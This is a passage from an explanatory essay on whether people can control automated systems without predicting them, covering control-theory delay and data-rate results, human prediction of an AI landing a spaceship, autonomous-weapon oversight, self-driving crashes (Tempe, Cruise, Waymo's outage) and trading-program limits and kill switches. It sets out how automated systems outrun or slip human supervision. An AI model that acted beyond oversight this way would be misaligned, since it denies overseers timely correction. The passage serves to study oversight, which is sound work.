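| 10 | 11.1 | About 47 per cent |

The wind and the steering are the same in every row, so the delay alone explains why a car that practically never reaches the barriers in one row would be past them almost half the time in another.

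A controller with delayed information has to act on a forecast, so its control can be only as good as that forecast. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2026), a lecture from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, uses a forecast to derive the best controller for a more general class of systems. The controller predicts the output at the time its input will take effect, and chooses the input that makes the predicted output equal the target. The output then misses the target only by the prediction error, so a ten-step delay would do no harm if someone could forecast the gusts perfectly.

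Delay matters less on a flat road, where a drift does not grow by itself. The variance is then *d* + 1, so a ten-step delay gives a standard deviation of 3.3 centimetres instead of 11.1. If the road is lowest in the middle and each drift shrinks by a tenth per step, the standard deviation never exceeds about 2.3 centimetres, however long the delay.

Foresight can make up for slow reactions. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, studied this trade-off in mountain biking, where the rider can see bends in the trail ahead but cannot anticipate the bumps. They define the net delay as the rider's reaction time minus the advance warning. On a flat road where each disturbance is at most one unit, the smallest worst-case error any controller can guarantee equals the net delay. *WheelCon* (2018), which describes a steering game for such experiments,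 also explains this result. A rider who reacts in five steps and sees three steps ahead can be pushed two units off course. With five steps of warning the error falls to zero, because in this model each step of warning offsets one step of reaction time.

Nakahira and colleagues calculate that if the rider's nerves carry only *R* bits per step, the error grows by 1/(2*ᴿ* − 1), so two bits per step would add a third of a unit. To test such effects, they had people follow a winding trail on a screen with a gaming wheel, and delayed the display, made the steering coarser, or did both. The published averages come from only four people, so they illustrate the formula more than they confirm it.

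In another experiment, a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. People's error when they faced both bumps and bends correlated at 0.57 with the sum of their errors on each alone. Nakahira and colleagues take this as support for treating the two tasks separately, with quick reflexes handling bumps and slower planning handling bends.

Balancing a stick on one's palm shows that practice cannot remove the effect of delay. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the stick as an upside-down pendulum on a moving cart. Suppose a person looks near the top of the stick and takes *τ* seconds to see and react. In the worst case, errors in what they see are then magnified by at least

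*e*^(*τp*), where *p* = √((*M* + *m*)*g*/(*Ml*))

Here *M* is the mass of the arm, *m* the mass of the stick, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *l* two-thirds of the stick's length. The larger *p* is, the faster the stick falls. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an arm of 3.25 kilograms and a light stick 1.5 metres long, the minimum magnification is about 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long it is about 6.7, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. This minimum holds however the brain decides to move the hand, and a person can lower it only by reacting faster or choosing a longer stick.

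### The data-rate theorem

A controller with prompt information may still have too little of it. Suppose all it knows is that the car is somewhere within a 10-centimetre stretch. After one step, the slope has stretched those 10 centimetres to 12. One bit of feedback, such as whether the car is in the left or right half, cuts the stretch to 6. With *R* bits per step, the width of the stretch changes by a factor of 1.2/2*ᴿ* before the next gust widens it again. It can stay bounded only if

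*R* > log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits per step

This is the data-rate theorem. For a linear system with several variables, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum data rate as the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors above 1. Parts of the system that shrink by themselves need no feedback. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) proves a related result, that sensor readings must carry enough information specifically about the unstable parts.

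On the sloping road, one yes-or-no answer every three steps would be enough to keep control, because a drift grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time. One every four steps would not be enough, because the drift would grow by a factor of 2.07. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the controller receives one message of fixed size at every step, one bit per message is enough for any growth factor that is at least 1 and less than 2.

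Their method can be applied to the bridge, where gusts push the car at most 2 centimetres. The controller receives only which side of the centre the car is on and steers 3 centimetres the other way. If the car starts 5 centimetres to the right, the slope takes it to 6, the steering brings it back to 3, and the worst gust returns it to 5. If it starts just right of the centre, the steering and the worst gust take it to 5 on the left. The car therefore stays within 5 centimetres of the centre, although the controller never receives its exact position and cannot predict the gusts.

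This rule eventually fails if gusts can be any size. Kostina and colleagues therefore occasionally use a bit to check whether the car is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops steering and searches ever wider ranges until it finds the car, then starts correcting again. This method assumes the steering can be as strong as necessary.

The theorem requires information only about what has happened, so it does not support the thesis that control needs forecasts. It also doesn't determine how close to the centre the car will stay. Suppose each step lasts a minute and the controller receives one report a day. The minimum is then 0.263 × 1,440, or about 379 bits a day, which would fit into a message of 48 characters. A daily message of that length can satisfy the theorem, but a drift would grow by a factor of about 10¹¹⁴ before the message arrived. The main problem would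 then be the delay, because the drift could be bounded and still be far too large for practical control.

A good average data rate may also not be enough if the connection is sometimes bad. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers controllers whose corrections have a maximum strength. These controllers need a connection that delivers enough information without error, because uncertainty could otherwise grow during a long run of faults beyond what they can correct. A company that monitors its cars by radio should therefore check the longest interruption as well as the average data rate.

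### Actions that cannot be undone

In all these calculations, a controller can correct a deviation after it occurs, but some actions can't be reversed. A saver can sell copper that the program bought, paying some fees and perhaps accepting a lower price. But the saver may never recover money that the program sent to a fraudster, even with immediate notice of the payment.

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by an unsupervised program would do irreversible harm. The probability of at least one such harm in 1,000 independent actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Correcting mistakes afterwards does not lower this probability. If a reviewer could recognise and block nine out of ten harmful actions before they happened, the probability would fall to about 10 per cent.

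Scharre's concept of damage potential combines irreversibility with delay. It is the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it, and it depends on the task, the surroundings, and how long the failure goes uncorrected. A thermostat that fails while its owner is away may leave the house cold. In the extreme case, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time.

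Scharre's preferred safeguard is for the machine to stop after each task and wait for a person's approval. This control depends on prediction, because the person has to judge what the proposed action will do. But predicting the effects of one action just before it happens is much easier than forecasting everything the weapon might do in a month.

People can also reduce their need for foresight by making actions reversible. If a bank holds every large payment for 24 hours, the saver can cancel one without having predicted it. An operating limit that forbids payments to new accounts also reduces the need for prediction. Someone still has to foresee the kind of harm, in this case fraud, to introduce such a limit, but they don't have to predict which payment will be fraudulent.

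### How well people predict machines

People who rely on foresight to protect themselves must be good at predicting. Kandul and colleagues tested this ability in 2022 with 119 students in Zurich, using a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first 50 to 75 per cent of recorded landings by an AI system and by a human player, and earned money for correctly guessing which would succeed. The researchers had adjusted the game so that the AI and the human did equally well.

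Some students knew who was flying and some did not. The table shows the share of landings that each group predicted correctly.

| | AI successes | Human successes | AI failures | Human failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knew who was flying** | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| **Did not know** | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students were worse at predicting the AI in every comparison. Knowing who was flying made no difference overall, so they probably did worse because the AI flew in an unfamiliar way. It tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them, whereas people usually steadied the ship above the landing pad first. The students also did not realise that they were worse at predicting the AI, so they would have had no reason to be more careful with it.

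If the students who knew whether the AI or a human was flying could have aborted every landing they expected to fail, they would have stopped about 54 per cent of the AI's failures and 66 per cent of the human's. They would also have needlessly aborted 38 per cent of the AI's successful landings. But the experiment measured only prediction, since no student could abort a landing or take over the controls. Kandul and colleagues' doubts about control therefore depend on their assumption that control requires prediction. A student who could nudge the ship and see how it responded might have saved some landings despite having predicted their outcome wrongly.

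Poor prediction can still weaken control by slowing people down. An "automation surprise" occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, often because the user is mistaken about which mode it is in. Scharre points out that a supervisor needs time to realise that a system is behaving wrongly and to work out what to do. On the sloping road, if an operator who normally reacts in five steps needed ten after a surprise, the standard deviation would rise from 4.2 to 11.1 centimetres.

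People may also react more slowly when automation leaves them only watching. These operators, whom engineers call "out of the loop", get less practice and may lose track of what the system is doing. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes greatly increased the operator's mental workload, because the operator had to work out what the machine was doing and then intervene quickly. UNIDIR therefore doubts that teams of people and machines would be enough to prevent accidents with autonomous weapons.

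### When each side is right

Whether a controller needs to forecast depends largely on how quickly it reacts compared with how quickly a deviation doubles. On the sloping road, a drift doubles in about four steps, so a controller that reacts in one step can manage with feedback, but one that needs ten must forecast. A manager who reads the portfolio program's trades each evening can correct a loss that would take months to double. If borrowing could make the loss double within an hour, the manager would have to foresee it or set a limit in advance.

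The thesis is more convincing about direct control by people than about control in general, because people are slow. The F-16 pilot's instructor could not save the jet by radio, but the automatic system could, without predicting the blackout. People who rely on a fast controller like this don't need to predict what the pilot, or a program that replaces the pilot, will do. They still need to predict that the controller will work, but it is a simpler machine.

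People can control a system without predicting its behaviour if they understand well how it responds to intervention, can intervene quickly enough, and can reverse its mistakes. Control does depend on prediction when an intervention might have the wrong effect, or when irreversible harm could occur before anyone can act. In the latter case, a reliable operating limit can replace a forecast of the system's behaviour, provided that the people who set it have foreseen the kind of harm.

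The case for banning autonomous weapons therefore depends on where and how a military would use them. Scharre thinks militaries could already use some lawfully in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they sufficiently limited where and for how long the weapons operate. The commander would then have to predict who might enter the area while the weapon is active, but not which target it will choose. No such limits would make a mistaken nuclear launch acceptable, and nobody could correct one afterwards, so Wallach's case for a ban is strongest for autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons.

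## Driving without a supervising driver

A car can kill somebody in less time than most people need to react, so a person or an automated system must foresee the danger or respond to it very quickly. Engineers and lawmakers classify automated cars largely by which of the two has that job.

### Who has to intervene

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task.

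| Level | Who drives | Who has to respond when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | A person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The driver |
| **1** | A person, with help in either steering or speed | The driver |
| **2** | The system steers and controls speed while a person watches | The driver, at once and possibly without warning |
| **3** | The system, in certain conditions | A person who takes over when the system asks |
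| **4** | The system, in certain conditions | The system |
| **5** | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, explains that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is that when the system cannot continue, a Level 3 car hands over to a person, with some warning, while a Level 4 car has to reach safety without a person's help. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi may still have a stop button, and remote staff may be able to advise the car, but its safety is not supposed to depend on either of them.

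The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when no individual is controlling its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers itself while a driver supervises meets the first condition but not the second. In *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the law firm Slaughter and May therefore expects "hands off, eyes on" features to fail the Act's self-driving test.

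To pass the test, a vehicle must also be able to drive safely and legally without a supervising driver. This means it must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car could pass on motorways and fail in city centres, so the test requires predicting outcomes on a given set of roads. This was possible for the imaginary car that failed only on winding roads.

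The second condition depends on why someone is watching, not on whether they could act in time. If a person in another city watched a car's video in order to brake it, the car would not count as autonomous, even if the connection was too slow for the braking to help. The definition was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. The government has since said it expects to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

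### How long people take to take over

A Level 3 car needs a person who can take over driving in time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

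Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), a car travels 38 metres in 1.9 seconds and 514 metres in 25.7 seconds.

A driver can take over quickly and still respond poorly. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues warned some drivers seven seconds before they reached an obstacle and others five seconds before. The drivers given five seconds decided faster but generally responded worse.

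Even at Level 3, a person is a safeguard only against problems that the car can predict, because drivers may be slow to take over. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, a car that asks the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The car can give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but it has to deal with a tyre that falls off the lorry ahead without the driver's help.

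### Faults and unforeseen situations

Two international standards for vehicle safety correspond roughly to loss of control and unpredictability. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken circuit or a software bug. For each hazard that a fault could cause, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it by reacting in time, which is called controllability. The easiest rated class of controllability covers hazards that at least 99 per cent of drivers could handle, and the hardest covers those that fewer than 90 per cent could.

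Together, the three ratings determine how strict the engineering must be, from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation gets a B if nearly every driver could handle it and a D if many could not. Removing the driver can therefore move the same fault from B to D, unless other people on the road could get out of the way.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has failed. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car whose parts all work perfectly can still crash into everything because it makes bad decisions. They wrote that no standard covered this at the time. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, now does. It covers hazards that arise because the design is inadequate for some situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. Developers classify situations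 by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to find the unknown hazardous ones and make the known ones safe.

The two standards overlap. Engineers using ISO 21448 also consider whether people could control a hazard, and a fault covered by ISO 26262 may surprise everyone. But a manufacturer that follows only ISO 26262 could build a car that never breaks but still meets situations it cannot handle.

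### A safe distance without a forecast

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed one way to limit how much unforeseen behaviour matters, a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They doubted that test driving could prove a car safe enough, since showing that it causes less than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles.

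Their simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. It assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as possible at any moment. Meanwhile, the following car may go on accelerating until it responds, and may then brake only moderately. The safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the following car's speed, *w* is the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* is the response time and *a* is the greatest acceleration during that time. The following car then brakes at *b* or harder, and the car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the car ahead needs to stop.

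Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. The table gives distances in metres for two response times.

| | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance before responding** | 10.3 | 32.3 |
| **Braking distance** | 55.1 | 66.1 |
| **Stopping distance of the car ahead** | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| **Safe distance** | 40.4 | 73.4 |

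The extra second of response time adds 33 metres. Keeping the following car under control requires its makers to know how quickly it responds and how well its brakes work, but it does not require predicting whether the driver ahead is about to brake, turn or answer the phone.

If the gap becomes too short, for example because another car has braked, the rule allows the following car the response time *ρ* to react. The car must then brake at *b* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will never hit the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

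The proof fails if any of the assumed limits is wrong. Take a car that keeps exactly 40.4 metres behind another and responds in half a second:

- If the car ahead brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and the following car can hit it at about 6 metres per second (23 kilometres an hour).
- If the following car's brakes are worn and manage only 3 instead of 4, it can hit the car ahead at 10.5 metres per second (38 kilometres an hour).
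- If the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead, the following car can hit it at about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres an hour).

A car could guard against the last case by treating every vehicle ahead as stationary. It would then have to stay 65 metres back, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep filling the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the limits, because each choice trades safety against traffic flow.

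The rule also cannot stop someone else from hitting the car, since a car hemmed in on a motorway has nowhere to go. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, notes that the prescribed braking may be harsh. It also states a "no comet" assumption that nothing enters the gap from outside, though a person might do so on a city street.

### The death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental driving system that Uber intended to develop to Level 4. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

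| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| **5.6** | The radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| **5.2 to 1.5** | The system changes its classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| **1.2** | The system recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| **0.2** | The system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
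| **0.02** | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 63 kilometres an hour |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions. It therefore treated one person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that most of them would stay where they were. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be heading across the road.

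People at Uber had foreseen such pedestrians. Operators had encountered them on test drives, and their training covered such encounters. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A person who saw the woman could have predicted her path, but the software could not.

Only the operator could have intervened. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so it designed the one-second delay partly to give her time to act. But the system did not alert her when the delay began, and the car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, leaving the car unsupervised. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

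The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It cites research suggesting that such inattention is common, because people are bad at monitoring machines and get worse at it as the machines become more reliable. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It recorded the remaining operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

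The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death without the operator's help. Uber had switched it off because its radar and the radar in Uber's own driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. It could have served as a simple backup, like the jet's collision avoidance system.

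Afterwards, Uber improved prediction by changing its software to keep each tracked object's history and allow for people crossing anywhere. To improve control, it left the Volvo's automatic braking on, put a second operator back in the car and used a camera system to warn operators who looked away for several seconds.

### The Cruise dragging, 2023

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Nobody was in the car, and no one was continuously monitoring it remotely. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

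A woman walked across the robotaxi's lane on a crossing and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven car hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later, the robotaxi began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The robotaxi did not need to predict exactly where she would land, which few people would have foreseen. Almost five seconds before it hit her, it predicted that her path and the other car's would meet, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Its camera then recorded the collision, and the robotaxi kept its speed. A driver who saw a person being hit a few metres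 away might have braked without knowing what would happen next.

The engineering investigation found that the Cruise robotaxi would have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her".

Earlier, while the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car had sped up from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left the car less time to respond when she came back.

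No person could have intervened in the twentieth of a second between the car stopping and starting to drag the woman. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. It stopped because its wheels were slipping, not because it had detected anyone underneath. If they had not slipped, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Keeping the car still until a person had checked the scene would have been the simplest way to prevent the dragging. The robotaxi pulled over because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact and, because of a map error, did not recognise that it was already in the outside lane. Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback, like an aeroplane's backup controller, but it relied on the same faulty picture of the surroundings as the rest of the system. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured getting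 cars moving again quickly because they had drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking traffic.

The regulator's control also depended on information from Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could take the whole fleet off the road by suspending a permit, but it says Cruise did not tell it about the dragging when they met the next day. The department suspended the permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November.

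### The San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though sometimes a car would first ask a remote worker to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of requests built up because so many cars asked for confirmation at once.

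An engineer who knew the rules could have predicted that each waiting car would stay put until somebody answered its request. But Waymo had not adequately prepared for hundreds of cars needing the same help within a few hours. Its confirmation rule dated from its early days, when its fleet was smaller, and had worked in smaller outages.

Waiting times can rise abruptly as a fleet grows. In an invented example, each car drives for five minutes between requests, and the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. With 400 cars, there would be at most 80 requests a minute, and the staff could keep up with almost no wait. With 800 cars, the staff would fall behind until each car received an answer only once every 800/100 = 8 minutes, spending five of those minutes driving and three waiting.

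In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

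*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Other Waymos got in the way of crews going to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. City records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city thinks this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

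Several people could intervene, but only slowly. Remote staff could release a car once they reached its request. Firefighters and police could move cars by hand, and did so in at least four incidents, although Waymo knew of only two. The mayor phoned a Waymo executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo had lost timely control over some of its cars, even though each car would still have followed the remote staff's answer when it arrived.

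Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. More remote staff, or an earlier decision to take cars off the road, would have prevented much of the harm. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more decisions at dark junctions to the cars.

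The Cruise and Waymo cases show why it is hard to choose what a car should do when it is unsure. Cruise's car moved without waiting for human guidance and dragged someone, while Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance as they waited for guidance. A sensible rule would keep a car that has just hit something where it is until somebody has checked, and would have a car that is only waiting for advice do so out of the way of traffic if it can.

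### Remote assistance and rules for fleets

Waymo's remote staff mainly answer questions sent by the car, which continues to drive itself. This avoids the danger of steering over a delayed video link, but a worker who only answers questions cannot correct a car that fails to detect that it needs help. The robotaxi in the Cruise case did not request help before it pulled over. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut shows the need to regulate remote assistance.

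Regulators lack some of the information they would need to do so. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the company could handle.

A fleet also changes how risk should be counted. If a thousand human drivers each had a small chance of freezing at a dark traffic light, a few would freeze in different places and others would drive round them, but a thousand cars running the same software may all freeze in the same hour. The yearly average of stopped cars could be the same, but emergency services can cope much more easily with one blocked street a day than with hundreds on one evening. Crash rates per mile do not show this difference.

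San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It points out that it has to prepare for a major earthquake, when fires and blocked roads are likely. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's current rulemaking to address. The city has the better argument, because Waymo's fixes deal with dark traffic lights, while an earthquake could cause a surge of many other kinds of questions for the remote staff.

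Under a California law, AB 1777, whose requirements for driverless cars took effect in July 2026, emergency services can send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Such an order could have helped at one of the fires during the power cut, when the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the area. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo moved from a street it was blocking.

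The law only works if the order reaches the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. A car that has lost its connection can't receive an answer from remote staff or an order to leave, so it needs a safe response of its own, such as parking away from the main traffic lanes.

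## Managing an investment portfolio without supervision

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it can park. The closest equivalent for an investment program is to sell everything and hold cash, which it can do only if somebody will buy. An investor's control over such a program therefore depends on the market as well as the software.

### Returns, trades and exposure

An investor may not foresee how prices will move, which trades the program will make, or the portfolio's exposure, which is how much it would lose if a given price fell. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others. For example, if an automated adviser always keeps 60 per cent of a customer's savings in shares and 40 per cent in bonds, the customer can work out its trades, but not whether shares will rise.

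Exposure is easy to overlook because it may not be visible in any single trade. Suppose the saver's program buys copper, shares in a mining company, and bonds issued by a country that depends on its copper mines. The saver can read all three trades without noticing that a fall in the copper price would hurt all of them. A saver who caps the program's total exposure to metals knows roughly how much it can lose if metals fall by a fifth, even without knowing which metals it will buy.

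### A $100 million portfolio

Suppose a program manages $100 million, and its daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent. It earns $30,000 a day on average, but a typical day's result is about $1 million above or below that. The chance of a gain tomorrow is about 51 per cent, so predicting whether the program will make or lose money is little better than tossing a coin.

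The investor can halve the risk without learning anything about tomorrow's prices by moving half the money into cash. The standard deviation then falls to $500,000. The chance of a gain is still 51 per cent, but the chance of losing more than $2 million in a day falls from about 2 per cent to about 1 in 36,000.

This works if the program can sell at once. Suppose instead that few people trade what it holds, so it has to sell in 25 equal parts, one at the end of each day. It then has $100 million at risk on the first day, $96 million on the second and $4 million on the last. If each day's return is independent of the others, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total result is

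1% × √(100² + 96² + … + 4²) ≈ 2.97

or about $3 million. For an exit over *n* days, it is √((*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/(6*n*)) million dollars.

| Days needed to sell everything | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 million |
| 5 | $1.5 million |
| 25 | $3.0 million |
| 100 | $5.8 million |

The market is equally unpredictable in every row. The investor has less control in the lower rows because the instruction to sell takes longer to have its full effect.

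When selling is slow, holding less reduces risk more than proportionally, because the exit is also shorter. At the same $4 million a day, a $48 million portfolio would take 12 days to sell, and the standard deviation would be about $1 million. Roughly halving the portfolio therefore reduces the standard deviation by about two-thirds.

The calculation assumes that selling does not push prices down and that extreme days are as rare as a normal distribution implies, but neither assumption is reliable in a crisis.

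### Limits, checks and kill switches

Investors, brokers and regulators rely on several kinds of operating limit.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Restricts by contract what the program may hold | Losses on permitted holdings |
| **Position limit** | Caps the size of a holding | Other holdings that fall at the same time |
| **Loss limit** | Sells after a set loss | The price at which the sale takes place |
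| **Pre-trade check** | Blocks an unacceptable order before it reaches the market | Losses on what the program already holds |
| **Kill switch** | Cancels orders that are still waiting | Everything the program has already bought |

If a trading program enforces its own limits, they may fail when the program does. American rules therefore require brokers to run some of the checks. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these brokers must block any order that would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit or the broker past a limit on its own capital. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with implausible prices or sizes. The checks apply whether a person or a computer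 generates the order.

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), generally requires these checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's program cannot raise its own limit. But the rule aims mainly to protect brokers and markets, and each broker uses its own business judgement to set the limits. A broker might reasonably set a credit limit far above the loss a particular saver could bear. The rule also does not cover ordinary futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

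The European Union regulates the trading firms themselves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to set limits before it starts using a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of products the algorithm trades, the number of trading venues it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. According to the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for financial firms, RTS 6 also requires checks such as price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and a maximum value for each order.

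RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough to trigger it. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everyone.

A kill switch does not sell what the program has bought. If the investor with $100 million pressed it tonight, the standard deviation of tomorrow's result would still be $1 million. Pressing the switch could even increase the risk if the program had just bought one share and was about to make a second trade to offset the first.

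### Price gaps and trading halts

The saver's program sells everything once the account has lost a tenth of its value. Suppose the account began with $100,000 and stands at $91,000 on Friday evening. Bad news arrives over the weekend, and on Monday every holding opens 10 per cent lower. The program sells at once, as the contract requires, but the account is now worth $81,900 and the saver has lost 18 per cent.

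To keep losses within a limit, the program has to sell while the account can still absorb the largest sudden fall in prices. If prices can fall by 10 per cent at once, no trigger can guarantee a maximum loss of 10 per cent on a fully invested account, because the program would have to sell before the account had lost anything. If the saver kept half the original sum in cash, the program could wait until the account had lost about 5 per cent.

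Exchanges can also stop trading. After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges tested a rule that halted trading in any large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. A halt can reduce an investor's control by preventing their program from selling, but it may also give someone else time to notice a faulty program and switch it off.

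### The quantitative funds in August 2007

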